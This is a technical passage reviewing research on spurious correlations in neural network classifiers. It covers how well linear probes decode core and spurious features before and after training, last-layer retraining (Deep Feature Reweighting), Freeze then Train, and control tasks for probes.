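This implies a limit on what a linear probe could decode. When d is large, the sign of x₁ determines which hidden units are active for nearly every input. Among inputs with the same x₁, the activations change linearly with x₂, so a linear probe's output at x₂ = 0 lies halfway between its outputs at −1 and +1. No threshold can put 0 on one side and both −1 and +1 on the other. On data where x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and x₂ is 0 half the time, a linear probe for whether x₂ is 0 can therefore be right at most about 75% of the time, and a linear rule applied directly to the input x₂ does just as well. The hidden layer may still carry the value of x₂, but the network has not computed whether x₂ is 0, which is the feature that predicts the label.

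A later theorem, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), describes a more complete loss of unused features. It considers data where the coordinates are independent given the label and only one of them separates the classes linearly. Under further technical conditions, if training converges, every hidden unit in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending only on that coordinate. No probe of the hidden layer, however powerful, could then recover anything else about the input. The theorem applies to an initialisation scale at which the hidden weights change substantially during training. A real network has finite width and trains for a finite time, so it may retain traces of the other coordinates from its random initial weights.

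### Decodability before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen measured how well a probe could decode each feature before training, and how training changed this. They call a feature enhanced if training raises its decodability and suppressed if training lowers it. The comparison with the untrained network matters because a network with random weights already preserves much of its input, as the random features in the Waterbirds experiment did.

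Their Trifeature images each show one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. They fitted linear probes to the upper layers of two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, using images in which the three features were uncorrelated. With seven classes per feature, chance was 14.3%. Before any training, colour was perfectly decodable from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Shape was less decodable and texture least, but both were well above chance. In a second dataset, small copies of one letter form the outline of a larger letter. Probes identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy from the same untrained AlexNet layer and about 25% from ResNet-50, against a chance level of 4.3%.

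They then trained the networks to classify one feature while the others were unrelated to the label. The feature that defined the label became more decodable, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The unrelated features became less decodable than in the untrained network but remained above chance. The networks had lost part of the irrelevant information, which fits neither complete compression nor the view that training leaves unused features unchanged.

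In the experiment closest to Shah and colleagues', two features both predicted the label perfectly, but one always ended up far more decodable than the other. When the features were colour and shape, a probe recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When they were shape and texture, shape was more decodable. In both cases, the more decodable feature had also been more decodable before training. Training can also make a feature harder to decode even when it predicts every training label. In AlexNet, the decodability of shape fell below its untrained level in two layers when colour also predicted the label, and that of texture did so in one layer when shape also predicted it. ResNet-50 likewise lost information about shape when it could use colour.

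Hermann and Lampinen also tried weaker correlations, where one feature defined the label and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of the images. The second feature's decodability generally stayed at its untrained level or fell below it, and the strength of the correlation made little difference. It rose slightly above that level only at 90%. So being partly useful for the task was not enough to make a feature more decodable.

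### An easy feature against a more reliable one

Their most detailed comparison of reliance and decodability used 32-bit strings. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature, the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit predicts the XOR on its own, so a network must combine them non-linearly.

The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples. The easy feature's agreement, which Hermann and Lampinen call its predictivity, varied from 50% to 100%. When it was below 90%, the best rule was to follow the hard feature. They trained a five-layer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, on 256 examples and repeated each setting five times. The network had about 53,000 weights, or about 200 per training example.

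Reliance on a feature was measured by testing the network on data where the other feature no longer predicted the label, and decodability by fitting a linear probe to the last hidden layer. When the easy feature had low predictivity, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network shifted towards it too early. At an easy predictivity of 80%, it already relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one, which would have given the right answer 90% of the time.

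A linear probe recovered the easy feature fairly accurately even when that feature was useless for the task, but it recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. To check whether the hard feature was present in a form that a linear probe misses, Hermann and Lampinen also tried non-linear probes trained on 2,048 examples, which did only slightly better.

The individual input bits were much easier to decode than their XOR. A linear probe could recover a single bit with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature built from those bits did not predict the label. If a probe recovers each of two bits with 80% accuracy and its errors are independent, combining its answers gives the correct XOR only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A network can therefore retain a fair amount of the raw input and still make the hard feature difficult to recover. The linear probe in the x₂ calculation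 above fails for a related reason, since the representation contains the necessary components but not their combination.

Before training, a probe recovered the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard feature only at chance. So when the hard feature was missing after training, the network had failed to learn it rather than erased it. In the Trifeature networks, a probe could decode shape and texture before training and decoded them less accurately afterwards. Hermann and Lampinen use the word "suppressed" for both cases, but only the Trifeature result shows that training removed decodable information.

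The course of training suggests why the easy feature had an advantage. The network learned it first even in runs where its predictivity was only 65%. Its decodability and the network's reliance on it peaked early, then declined as the network learned the hard feature. Even at the end of training, the network used the hard feature less than 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen attribute the advantage to how easily the network could extract each feature from the start, an idea that later work formalised as availability.

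The two papers gave reason to suspect that a classifier that ignores a feature may also fail to represent it. Shah and colleagues had shown that a network could completely ignore a perfectly predictive feature, and Hermann and Lampinen had shown that such a feature could become less decodable or never become decodable. Hermann and Lampinen warned practitioners not to assume that a network represents every feature relevant to the label. But the evidence did not establish that ignored features are generally absent, because nobody had yet measured both use and decodability on MNIST-CIFAR, and the Trifeature probes had found partial losses. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Dominoes two years later.

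### MNIST-CIFAR re-examined in 2026

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) returned to MNIST-CIFAR and analysed the network's weights. The singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into components. Each component responds to one pattern in the layer's input, and its singular value is the strength with which it passes that response on. The way these components change during training is called "spectral dynamics". In a range of larger networks, Yunis found that the strongest components grow disproportionately and that deleting the weaker half of the components after training barely affects performance. This suggests that the strongest components contain most of what the network has learned to use.

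Yunis trained a four-layer perceptron on MNIST-CIFAR and examined the first layer. Its two strongest components detected digits and showed little signal from the vehicle half of the image. To test which half the network used, Yunis swapped the classes in one half, for example replacing each 0 with a 1, while leaving the label and the other half unchanged. Swapping the digits raised the error to nearly 100%, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. These results agree with Shah and colleagues' finding and link it to particular directions in the weights.

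Yunis then blocked those directions. After each round of training, Yunis recorded the input patterns of the three strongest components in every layer except the last, then trained a new network from fresh random weights without letting it use any of the recorded patterns. The method multiplies the weights W and each gradient ∇W on the right by I − VVᵀ, where the columns of V are the recorded patterns. This removes the part of the weights and updates that lies along those patterns.

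This continued for up to 50 rounds. The rounds just after the first found finer and finer details of the digits. Later networks began to use the vehicles, and swapping the vehicles eventually produced error rates above 60%. Training error stayed near zero throughout, while error on new images rose. So the network could have fit the training data using the vehicles from the start, but the directions that ordinary training strengthened first kept it from doing so. In a larger test, however, blocking directions barely helped. When Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet classes and probed them on a different dataset, an ensemble built this way scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for an ensemble whose networks differed only in their random starting weights.

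Yunis also fitted a linear probe to distinguish cars from trucks, because output tests can miss information in the middle of a network. The probe used the combined middle-layer activations of five networks. Its accuracy was 65.1% (± 0.5) for networks from early rounds and 69.3% (± 3.9) for networks from late rounds, where chance is 50%. The digits must have been uninformative in the probe's test data, since otherwise the probe could have scored close to 100% by using them. The early networks therefore carried some information about the vehicle, even though their outputs hardly depended on it. This is evidence against the strongest reading of the 2020 results, that an ignored feature disappears entirely from the representation.

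The probe figures support little beyond that. Yunis cautions that they are probably too high, because the probe is nearly as large as the original network and can do some of the learning itself. The 4.2-point gap between early and late networks is about as large as the uncertainty in the late figure, so it is weak evidence that the later networks represent vehicles better. The early group also combines five networks from several rounds, some of which may have trained with digit patterns already blocked. Most importantly, Yunis did not probe an untrained network. Random weights alone might preserve enough of the photograph to reach 65%, in which case training did not make the vehicle any more decodable. If an untrained network scored above 65%, training on MNIST-CIFAR would have suppressed the vehicle in Hermann and Lampinen's sense.

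## Reading the core feature out of a classifier that fails

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much classifiers used the core feature and how well it could be decoded from the same networks. The classifiers did badly on minority examples, and some got every one of them wrong. Yet in most cases a linear probe could still recover the core feature with high accuracy. This suggested that refitting the last layer would often be enough to fix such failures. Many researchers had instead blamed them on poor representations and concluded that the whole network had to be trained differently.

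### Waterbirds with the backgrounds removed

In their first experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths ρ. For ρ = 1, they discarded the minority images, and for ρ = 0.5, they replaced the backgrounds of as few images as possible. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey.

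| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| ρ = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| ρ = 1 | 38.4% | 94.6% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points on ordinary images but barely lowered it on grey ones. At ρ = 1 the background alone gives the right label for every training image, so the network could have fit the training labels without using the bird. Yet with the background removed, it distinguished the birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. Information about the bird must have reached the output, where a conflicting background could outweigh it.

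The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images (middle column) was about the same as that of the network trained at ρ = 0.95. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently disrupt a classifier without any learned correlation, so low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network learned one.

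The team also reversed the task, so that the background defined the label and the bird was the spurious feature. The results were nearly the same. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.2% to 77.4% and then 36.1% as ρ rose, but stayed above 92% when they removed the birds. A pretrained ResNet-50 is therefore not strongly biased towards backgrounds over birds, which makes Waterbirds a poor test of what happens when the spurious feature is much easier to learn.

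### Dominoes at three correlation strengths

Dominoes provides that test. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random weights at ρ = 0.95, 0.99 and 1, and set aside 20% of the training data, balanced by group, to fit a logistic-regression probe. For each network they reported worst-group accuracy on ordinary images, on images with the digit blacked out, and for the probe on ordinary images. (*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) uses the same three measures to compare two training algorithms, Adam and SGD.)

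At ρ = 1 the classifiers scored 0% in the worst group, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that such networks rely entirely on the digit. But on MNIST-MNIST, the probe recovered the core feature with 99% accuracy, even though the network's predictions never followed that feature when it conflicted with the digit. For the other two versions, the paper's appendix says only that the probe's accuracy was comparable to a baseline, which implies roughly 92% on MNIST-Fashion and 61% on MNIST-CIFAR.

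At ρ = 0.95 and 0.99, the probe did well on all three versions, almost matching a network trained and tested on the core half alone. The team concluded that the core feature can be decoded with high accuracy if ρ is below 1 or if the gap in complexity between the two features is smaller than in MNIST-CIFAR.

The baseline affects how much we can learn from the second condition. The team obtained it by training a network only on the digits in the top half and then fitting a probe for the bottom half on its activations.

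| Version | Classifier at ρ = 1 | Probe on that classifier | Probe on a network trained only on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 0% | 99% | 92.5% |
| MNIST-Fashion | 0% | about 92% | 92.1% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0% | about 61% | 61.4% |

A probe separated coats from dresses equally well using features from a network that had never seen clothing and features from one trained on thousands of clothing images. This is plausible because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, and filters that detect the strokes of a digit also respond to the outline of a coat. At ρ = 1, then, only the MNIST-MNIST result is evidence that the network learned something from the core half itself. The core feature is also decodable on MNIST-Fashion, but training on the digits alone could account for that. The evidence for the first condition is stronger, since the probe beat the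 baseline on all three versions at ρ = 0.95 and 0.99.

A further experiment used a small convolutional network and more values of ρ on ColorMNIST. In this dataset, the label is one of five pairs of digits (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), and each class has a colour that appears in a share ρ of its training images.

| ρ | Classifier, worst group | After refitting the last layer on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
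| 0.8 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

With no correlation, the classifier scored 94.5%. Between ρ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.95, its worst-group accuracy fell by 44 points, while the refitted layer's fell by 2. Decodability also fell as the correlation strengthened, but much later and by much less. Even at ρ = 1, it remained far above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes.

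### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues made a method out of replacing the last layer with such a probe, and called it Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the full training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Record the network's 2,048 activations for each validation image, and rescale each activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the images used for refitting.
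3. Balance the groups. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background, so keep all the waterbirds and a random 133 from each landbird group, 532 images in total.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. To choose its strength, fit on half of the validation data and compare worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on all of it.
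5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The new last layer is itself overparameterised, with 2,048 weights fitted to 532 images, which is why the penalty helps. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85%, and averaging three fits raised this to 88.6%.

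The balancing method mattered more. When the team refitted the last layer on CelebA's validation set by showing rare groups more often, instead of discarding images from the common ones, worst-group accuracy was only 67.7%. The two refits also differed in their penalty and training algorithm, so the balancing may not explain the whole gap, but Sagawa and colleagues had also found that subsampling worked better than reweighting. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why refitting had sometimes helped even on imbalanced data. They found no improvement over ERM when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training set, and large improvements when the held-out data were better balanced. Refitting on fresh images is therefore not enough. But a balanced set can be hard to get, and *Reproducibility study on how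 to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that it may contain very few images when data are scarce and the correlation is strong.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Share of ERM's worst-group error that DFR removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 72% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 78% |
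| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 26% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 33% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO, though it needs group labels only for the validation set and group DRO needs them for the entire training set. But with DFR, average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. A classifier that gives the background less weight makes less use of a cue that is right for 95% of images in those proportions.

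The ERM and DFR classifiers differ only in their last layer, so any difference in their accuracy must come from that layer's weights. On Waterbirds, DFR's weights removed 72% of the worst-group error. The resulting worst-group accuracy of 92.9% is about what the team's network achieved when trained at ρ = 0.5, so little is left to explain. On the two text datasets, most of the error remained. Some of that may come from a poor representation, but it may also come from examples that are hard for any method, and group DRO, which trains every layer, did not do much better.

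Changing the training settings also affected the ERM network's worst-group accuracy much more than the accuracy after DFR. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and image augmentation on Waterbirds, the ERM network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, compared with 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR. Even in the worst of the eight classifiers, the bird type could be decoded from the representation with at least 88% worst-group accuracy.

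Refitting on training images instead of validation images worked less well, especially on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 80.7%. The team then removed all blond men from the data used to train the network and brought them back only for the refit. ERM alone now scored 21.7%, but refitting raised this to 89.0%, so refitting worked better on a network trained without blond men than on one trained with them. This is probably because the network memorises the minority examples it trains on. Its activations for those examples differ from its activations for new ones, so a last layer fitted to them transfers poorly to new examples. On Waterbirds the same change made no real difference (89.9% against 90.2%).

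Some unwanted preferences come from layers before the last. On images where texture and shape conflict, a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on images with their original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting the last layer also can't recover information lost earlier in the network. Many image networks average their activations over all positions before the last layer, and *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) argues that this mixes core and spurious features that were still separate in the earlier feature maps.

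### Whether robust training learns better features

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied DFR to networks trained in different ways to find out what group DRO improves if ERM representations already contain the core feature. They added two datasets of images unlike those in ImageNet. FMOW consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use, and the spurious attribute is the world region. CXR-14 consists of chest X-rays labelled for collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition.

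The group DRO figures below come from the point in training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest (early stopping).

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM after DFR | Group DRO after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
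| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Before the refit, group DRO led by up to 47 points. Afterwards the two were within 2 points of each other on every dataset, and ERM was slightly ahead on two of them. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks except on FMOW, where the validation images are also more recent than the training images, so the refit adapts the network to newer pictures as well. Group DRO had apparently found a nearly optimal last layer and otherwise learned much the same features as ERM. (CXR-14 has no group labels for its training images, which rules out group DRO there.)

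Early stopping had a similar explanation. Without it, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.5%, but DFR raised it to 88.2%. Late in training, the final-layer weights had shifted towards the background, while the features still held most of the information about the bird. Under ERM, five passes through the data were enough for nearly the best decodability on the datasets tested, and further training neither helped nor hurt. With group reweighting on CelebA, however, training to the end gave 85.4% after DFR, compared with 89.8% for the early-stopped network, so some information about hair colour had probably become harder to decode.

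Regularisation also mostly affected the last layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest after it. On MultiNLI, a moderate penalty changed little, but a very strong one reduced accuracy after DFR from 73.8% to 39.9%. FMOW was the only image dataset where some weight decay seemed to help the representation.

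Augmentation, which alters training images at random, had mixed effects. AugMix gave the best results on every dataset, though training without augmentation was competitive on all but the X-rays. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, cut accuracy after DFR on FMOW from 42% to 30%. Random Erasing, which blanks out rectangles, lowered accuracy after DFR on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suspect this is because a rectangle can easily cover the whole bird but rarely the whole background, which would push the network to rely on the background.

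### What pretraining and the correlated data each contribute

These refits all started from pretrained networks, so the core feature might have come from pretraining alone. Both teams checked this by applying DFR to networks that had never been trained on the target dataset. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 88.7% from a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 and 92.9% after fine-tuning. Starting from random weights, they obtained only 53.9%, because Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few to learn bird type from scratch. Bird type is therefore decodable mostly because of ImageNet pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. With ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, they reached 94% without any Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it.

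CelebA gives better evidence. A ResNet-50 trained on it from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, which DFR raised to 85.0%. The frozen ImageNet network reached only 73.1%. So ordinary training on the correlated data taught the network to represent hair colour, even though the resulting classifier failed on most blond men. However, although 94% of blond people in CelebA are women, people who are not blond divide almost evenly between the sexes, so ρ is only about 0.55 and gender alone would predict the label poorly. A network therefore benefits much more from learning hair colour in CelebA than from learning bird type in Waterbirds.

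The largest gain was on MultiNLI. Izmailov and colleagues first applied DFR to BERT-Base, a pretrained language model, before any training on the task. It scored 37.4%, barely better than guessing among three classes. After ERM training it scored 73.8%. In Hermann and Lampinen's terms, training on correlated data had enhanced the core feature. Pretraining was still necessary, because the same architecture trained from random weights reached only 45.4%.

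The team also fitted probes for the spurious feature. On MultiNLI, training made negation easier to decode too, with worst-group accuracy for BERT-Base rising from 69.9% to 83.6%. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many networks even though their classifiers relied on it, so a feature can become less decodable during training and still strongly influence the output.

### Accuracy, architecture and model size

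Izmailov and colleagues then compared many architectures and kinds of pretraining, using 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMOW and CXR-14. On every dataset but CXR-14, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with in-distribution accuracy, which is average accuracy on data with the training set's group proportions. The relationship was weaker before DFR. Many Waterbirds models had worst-group accuracies near 20% whatever their average accuracy, so average accuracy was a better indicator of what these models represented than of how they used it.

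DFR helped much less on CXR-14 because the dataset contains no healthy patients with a chest drain. The team therefore could not build a balanced set in which the drain and the disease are unrelated, and had to refit on all the validation data.

The best model, a ConvNeXt Large with further pretraining, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after DFR, above any result that the team knew of in 2022. The type of architecture mattered less than accuracy, since convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. Different kinds of pretraining also followed it. Supervised ImageNet training worked best for a ResNet-50, but methods that learn without labels came close.

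For model size itself, the most direct comparison is on MultiNLI, where the team tested two sizes of BERT and of its successor DeBERTa.

| Model | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, after DFR | Worst group, probe for negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT-Large | 70.6% | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 80.4% | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 81.2% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

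In both families, the core feature was more decodable in the larger model and the spurious feature was less decodable. But the gains of 2.8 and 2.5 points are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. With DFR applied before any training on MultiNLI, DeBERTa-Large was already about 3 points ahead of DeBERTa-Base, so extra capacity during training on the correlated data may not explain its advantage. BERT-Large started 3 points behind BERT-Base, though both were close to chance.

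These results make it unlikely that the larger models in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments fail because size destroys the core feature. In their Waterbirds experiments, large reweighted models did badly on representations that gave good results with balanced data, so the extra capacity had made the final weights worse. Neither study trained networks of several sizes from random weights at the same ρ and probed each one. That comparison would separate the effect of capacity on the representation from the effect of pretraining.

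### Why the earlier experiments found less

Hermann and Lampinen had found core features that a probe could not recover, and Shah and colleagues had found networks that ignored a complex feature altogether. The 2022 results are compatible with both findings because the conditions differed in several ways.

Most of Shah and colleagues' experiments had ρ = 1, where a network can classify every training example correctly without learning the complex feature. Kirichenko and colleagues reproduced the 0% worst-group accuracy at ρ = 1, and on MNIST-CIFAR their probe did little better than chance. Yunis later found a similar probe accuracy of 65.1% on the same pairing. Decodability on MNIST-CIFAR was high only at ρ = 0.99 and below, values that Shah and colleagues had not tried on those images.

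The value of ρ can't explain why the hard feature was missing in Hermann and Lampinen's bit-string experiments, since many of their training sets included examples where the easy feature was wrong. But their hard feature was wrong for 10% of examples, while the bird in Waterbirds and the bottom half in Dominoes always match the label. When the easy feature was right more than 90% of the time, it predicted the label better than the hard one, and a network lost little accuracy by never learning the hard one. They also trained on only 256 examples. When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, it was wrong on about 51 of these, few enough for a network with 53,000 weights to memorise.

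The gap in complexity was large too, since the network had to learn the hard feature, an XOR, from scratch. By contrast, a network trained on ImageNet already separates waterbirds from landbirds with 88.7% worst-group accuracy, and even filters learned from digits largely separate coats from dresses. Among these studies, only the Dominoes experiment varied both ρ and the complexity of the core feature, and none varied the reliability of the core feature or the amount of data while holding the rest fixed. The relative importance of the four differences therefore remains unclear.

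The two groups also used probes to answer different questions. Hermann and Lampinen asked whether training had made a feature less decodable, while Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether enough of the feature remained to classify minority examples correctly. The latter did not report how well a probe would have done on an untrained ResNet-20. A network could lose part of a feature during training and still pass the second test, as may have happened on MNIST-Fashion at ρ = 1.

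## What a successful probe does and does not show

A linear probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that a failing classifier learned the core feature, although Kirichenko and colleagues concluded this when a probe recovered the feature from such a network. The feature may have been decodable before training, or the probe may have learned it from its own training data. Even if the network did learn the feature, its output may not depend on it.

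### Comparison with a network that skipped the training

To test whether training made the core feature more decodable, we can fit the same probe to a network that did not go through that training. What the difference means depends on which network we choose. An untrained network shows how much information is still decodable after passing through random weights, which can be a lot, as Hermann and Lampinen found. A pretrained network shows how much of the decodable information came from pretraining, which was most of it on Waterbirds. The Dominoes network trained only on digits shows how decodable the core feature is after training on the spurious feature alone.

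The origin of a feature matters for the claim that ordinary training on correlated data teaches a network the core feature. It does not matter for repairing a classifier, because last-layer retraining works with ImageNet features as well as with any others.

### When training makes the core feature harder to decode

The comparison can also show that the core feature has become less decodable. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) fitted probes to pretrained networks before and after fine-tuning them by ERM. When enough of the labels were wrong, the probe did worse after fine-tuning.

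Their explanation uses a model in which the input has a core part x₁ and a spurious part x₂. In the training data,

y = x₁β + ε_core and x₂ = yγᵀ + ε_spu,

where β and γ are fixed vectors of length 1, and the two ε terms are independent noise with variances η_core² and η_spu². The label y, here a number rather than a class, depends on the core part, and the spurious part is a noisy copy of the label. In the test data x₂ is just ε_spu, so it carries no information about y. The network computes xWb, where W produces a representation with few entries and b is the last layer. It trains on unlimited data with a squared-error loss, and probing means refitting b on test data.

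The training loss is lowest when the network combines the two parts and gives more weight to the less noisy one. The best weight on the core part is

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²),

and the spurious part gets 1 − α. As long as the spurious part is noisy at all, using the core part lowers the loss, which is why the network learns it.

Suppose the representation has a single entry, which holds this weighted sum. On test data, the spurious part contributes only noise. To bring the core part back to full size, the probe must multiply the entry by 1/α, which also multiplies the noise. The squared error is then 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the smallest possible. If the core noise has a tenth of the variance of the spurious noise, the error is 10% above the minimum. If it has four times the variance, the error is five times the minimum. (The probe can reduce this somewhat by scaling up less, but then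 it underestimates the core part.)

Theorem 1 gives the same factor as an upper limit for representations with more entries, approached as training continues, provided that η_core is below η_spu, so the error is at most twice the minimum. When η_core is larger, Theorem 2 gives a lower limit on the error, which can be as high as 1 + η_core²/(2η_spu²) times the minimum. Theorem 2 assumes that no combination of the representation's entries depends on x₂ alone, since a probe could use such a combination to subtract the noise. The representation (3a, y) from the opening example would not have this extra error, because it keeps the two features in separate coordinates.

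In the image experiments, a feature's noise is the share of training images in which it disagrees with the label, so the spurious noise is 1 − ρ. Ye and colleagues raised the core noise by flipping labels in the data used for training and probing, and kept the test labels correct. They report the lower of two accuracies, one for each value of the spurious feature, rather than the lowest accuracy among four groups.

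On Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised the probe's accuracy by 1.8 points when the labels were correct and lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were wrong. Fine-tuning was already harmful when 6% of labels were wrong, just above the spurious noise of 5%. On a version of CelebA with 6% spurious noise, the gain shrank from 2.5 points with correct labels to 0.5 points with 10% wrong. The theorems compare a probe with the best possible predictor, not with pretrained features, so they don't predict exactly where fine-tuning becomes harmful.

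The proposed remedy, Freeze then Train, applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the pretrained features and freezes the resulting features. PCA finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Because it doesn't use the labels, it can't discard a feature for predicting them less well than another. A second copy of the pretrained network then learns the remaining features by ERM, before the usual refit of the last layer. Theorem 3 states that, with enough frozen features, the error in the linear model approaches the minimum at almost all noise levels.

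| Wrong labels on Waterbirds | ERM features | Freeze then Train, a quarter of features frozen | PCA features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

With 10% wrong labels, the method beat ERM by 4.8 points. But PCA features taken from the pretrained network without fine-tuning did slightly better than the method, so the benefit at that noise level probably comes from preserving features learned in ImageNet pretraining. Averaged over noise levels, the method beat ERM by 1.7 points on Waterbirds, 0.3 on CelebA and 4.1 on Dominoes.

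The theorems leave out how hard a feature is to learn, since both parts of the input are linearly related to the label, but difficulty affects what a probe can recover. Kirichenko and colleagues' probe did far worse on MNIST-CIFAR than on MNIST-MNIST at ρ = 1 with correct labels, where both noises are zero and neither theorem applies. Hermann and Lampinen's networks sometimes relied on the easy feature even though the hard one matched the label more often, and a probe then failed to recover the hard one reliably. The noise comparison in Theorem 1 would favour the hard feature there, so it can't by itself explain why the network failed to learn it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their remedy, Freeze then Train, which may do no better than ERM if the core feature is too complex for an unsupervised method to find.

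### Whether the probe does the learning

A probe is itself a trained classifier. If a representation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any feature from it, including one the network never computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers. Its probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The same words recur in the test sentences, so memorisation also raises test accuracy.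 Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. This favours linear probes, although even the linear one memorised a good deal. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which representation looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and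 Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe memorise the random tags.

Control tasks remain a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as one. However, researchers disagree about how to interpret them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks lack the ambiguity that makes the real task difficult, because each word always gets the same random tag, whereas a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. The score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so it isn't a pure measure of the probe's capacity.

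Random labels for individual photographs would be useless as a control, because every probe would score at chance on new photographs. A control for Waterbirds could instead assign each of the 200 species to one of two classes at random and fit a probe to that division. If this probe did as well as one trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds, the representation would distinguish species, but the waterbird probe would be learning which species count as waterbirds.

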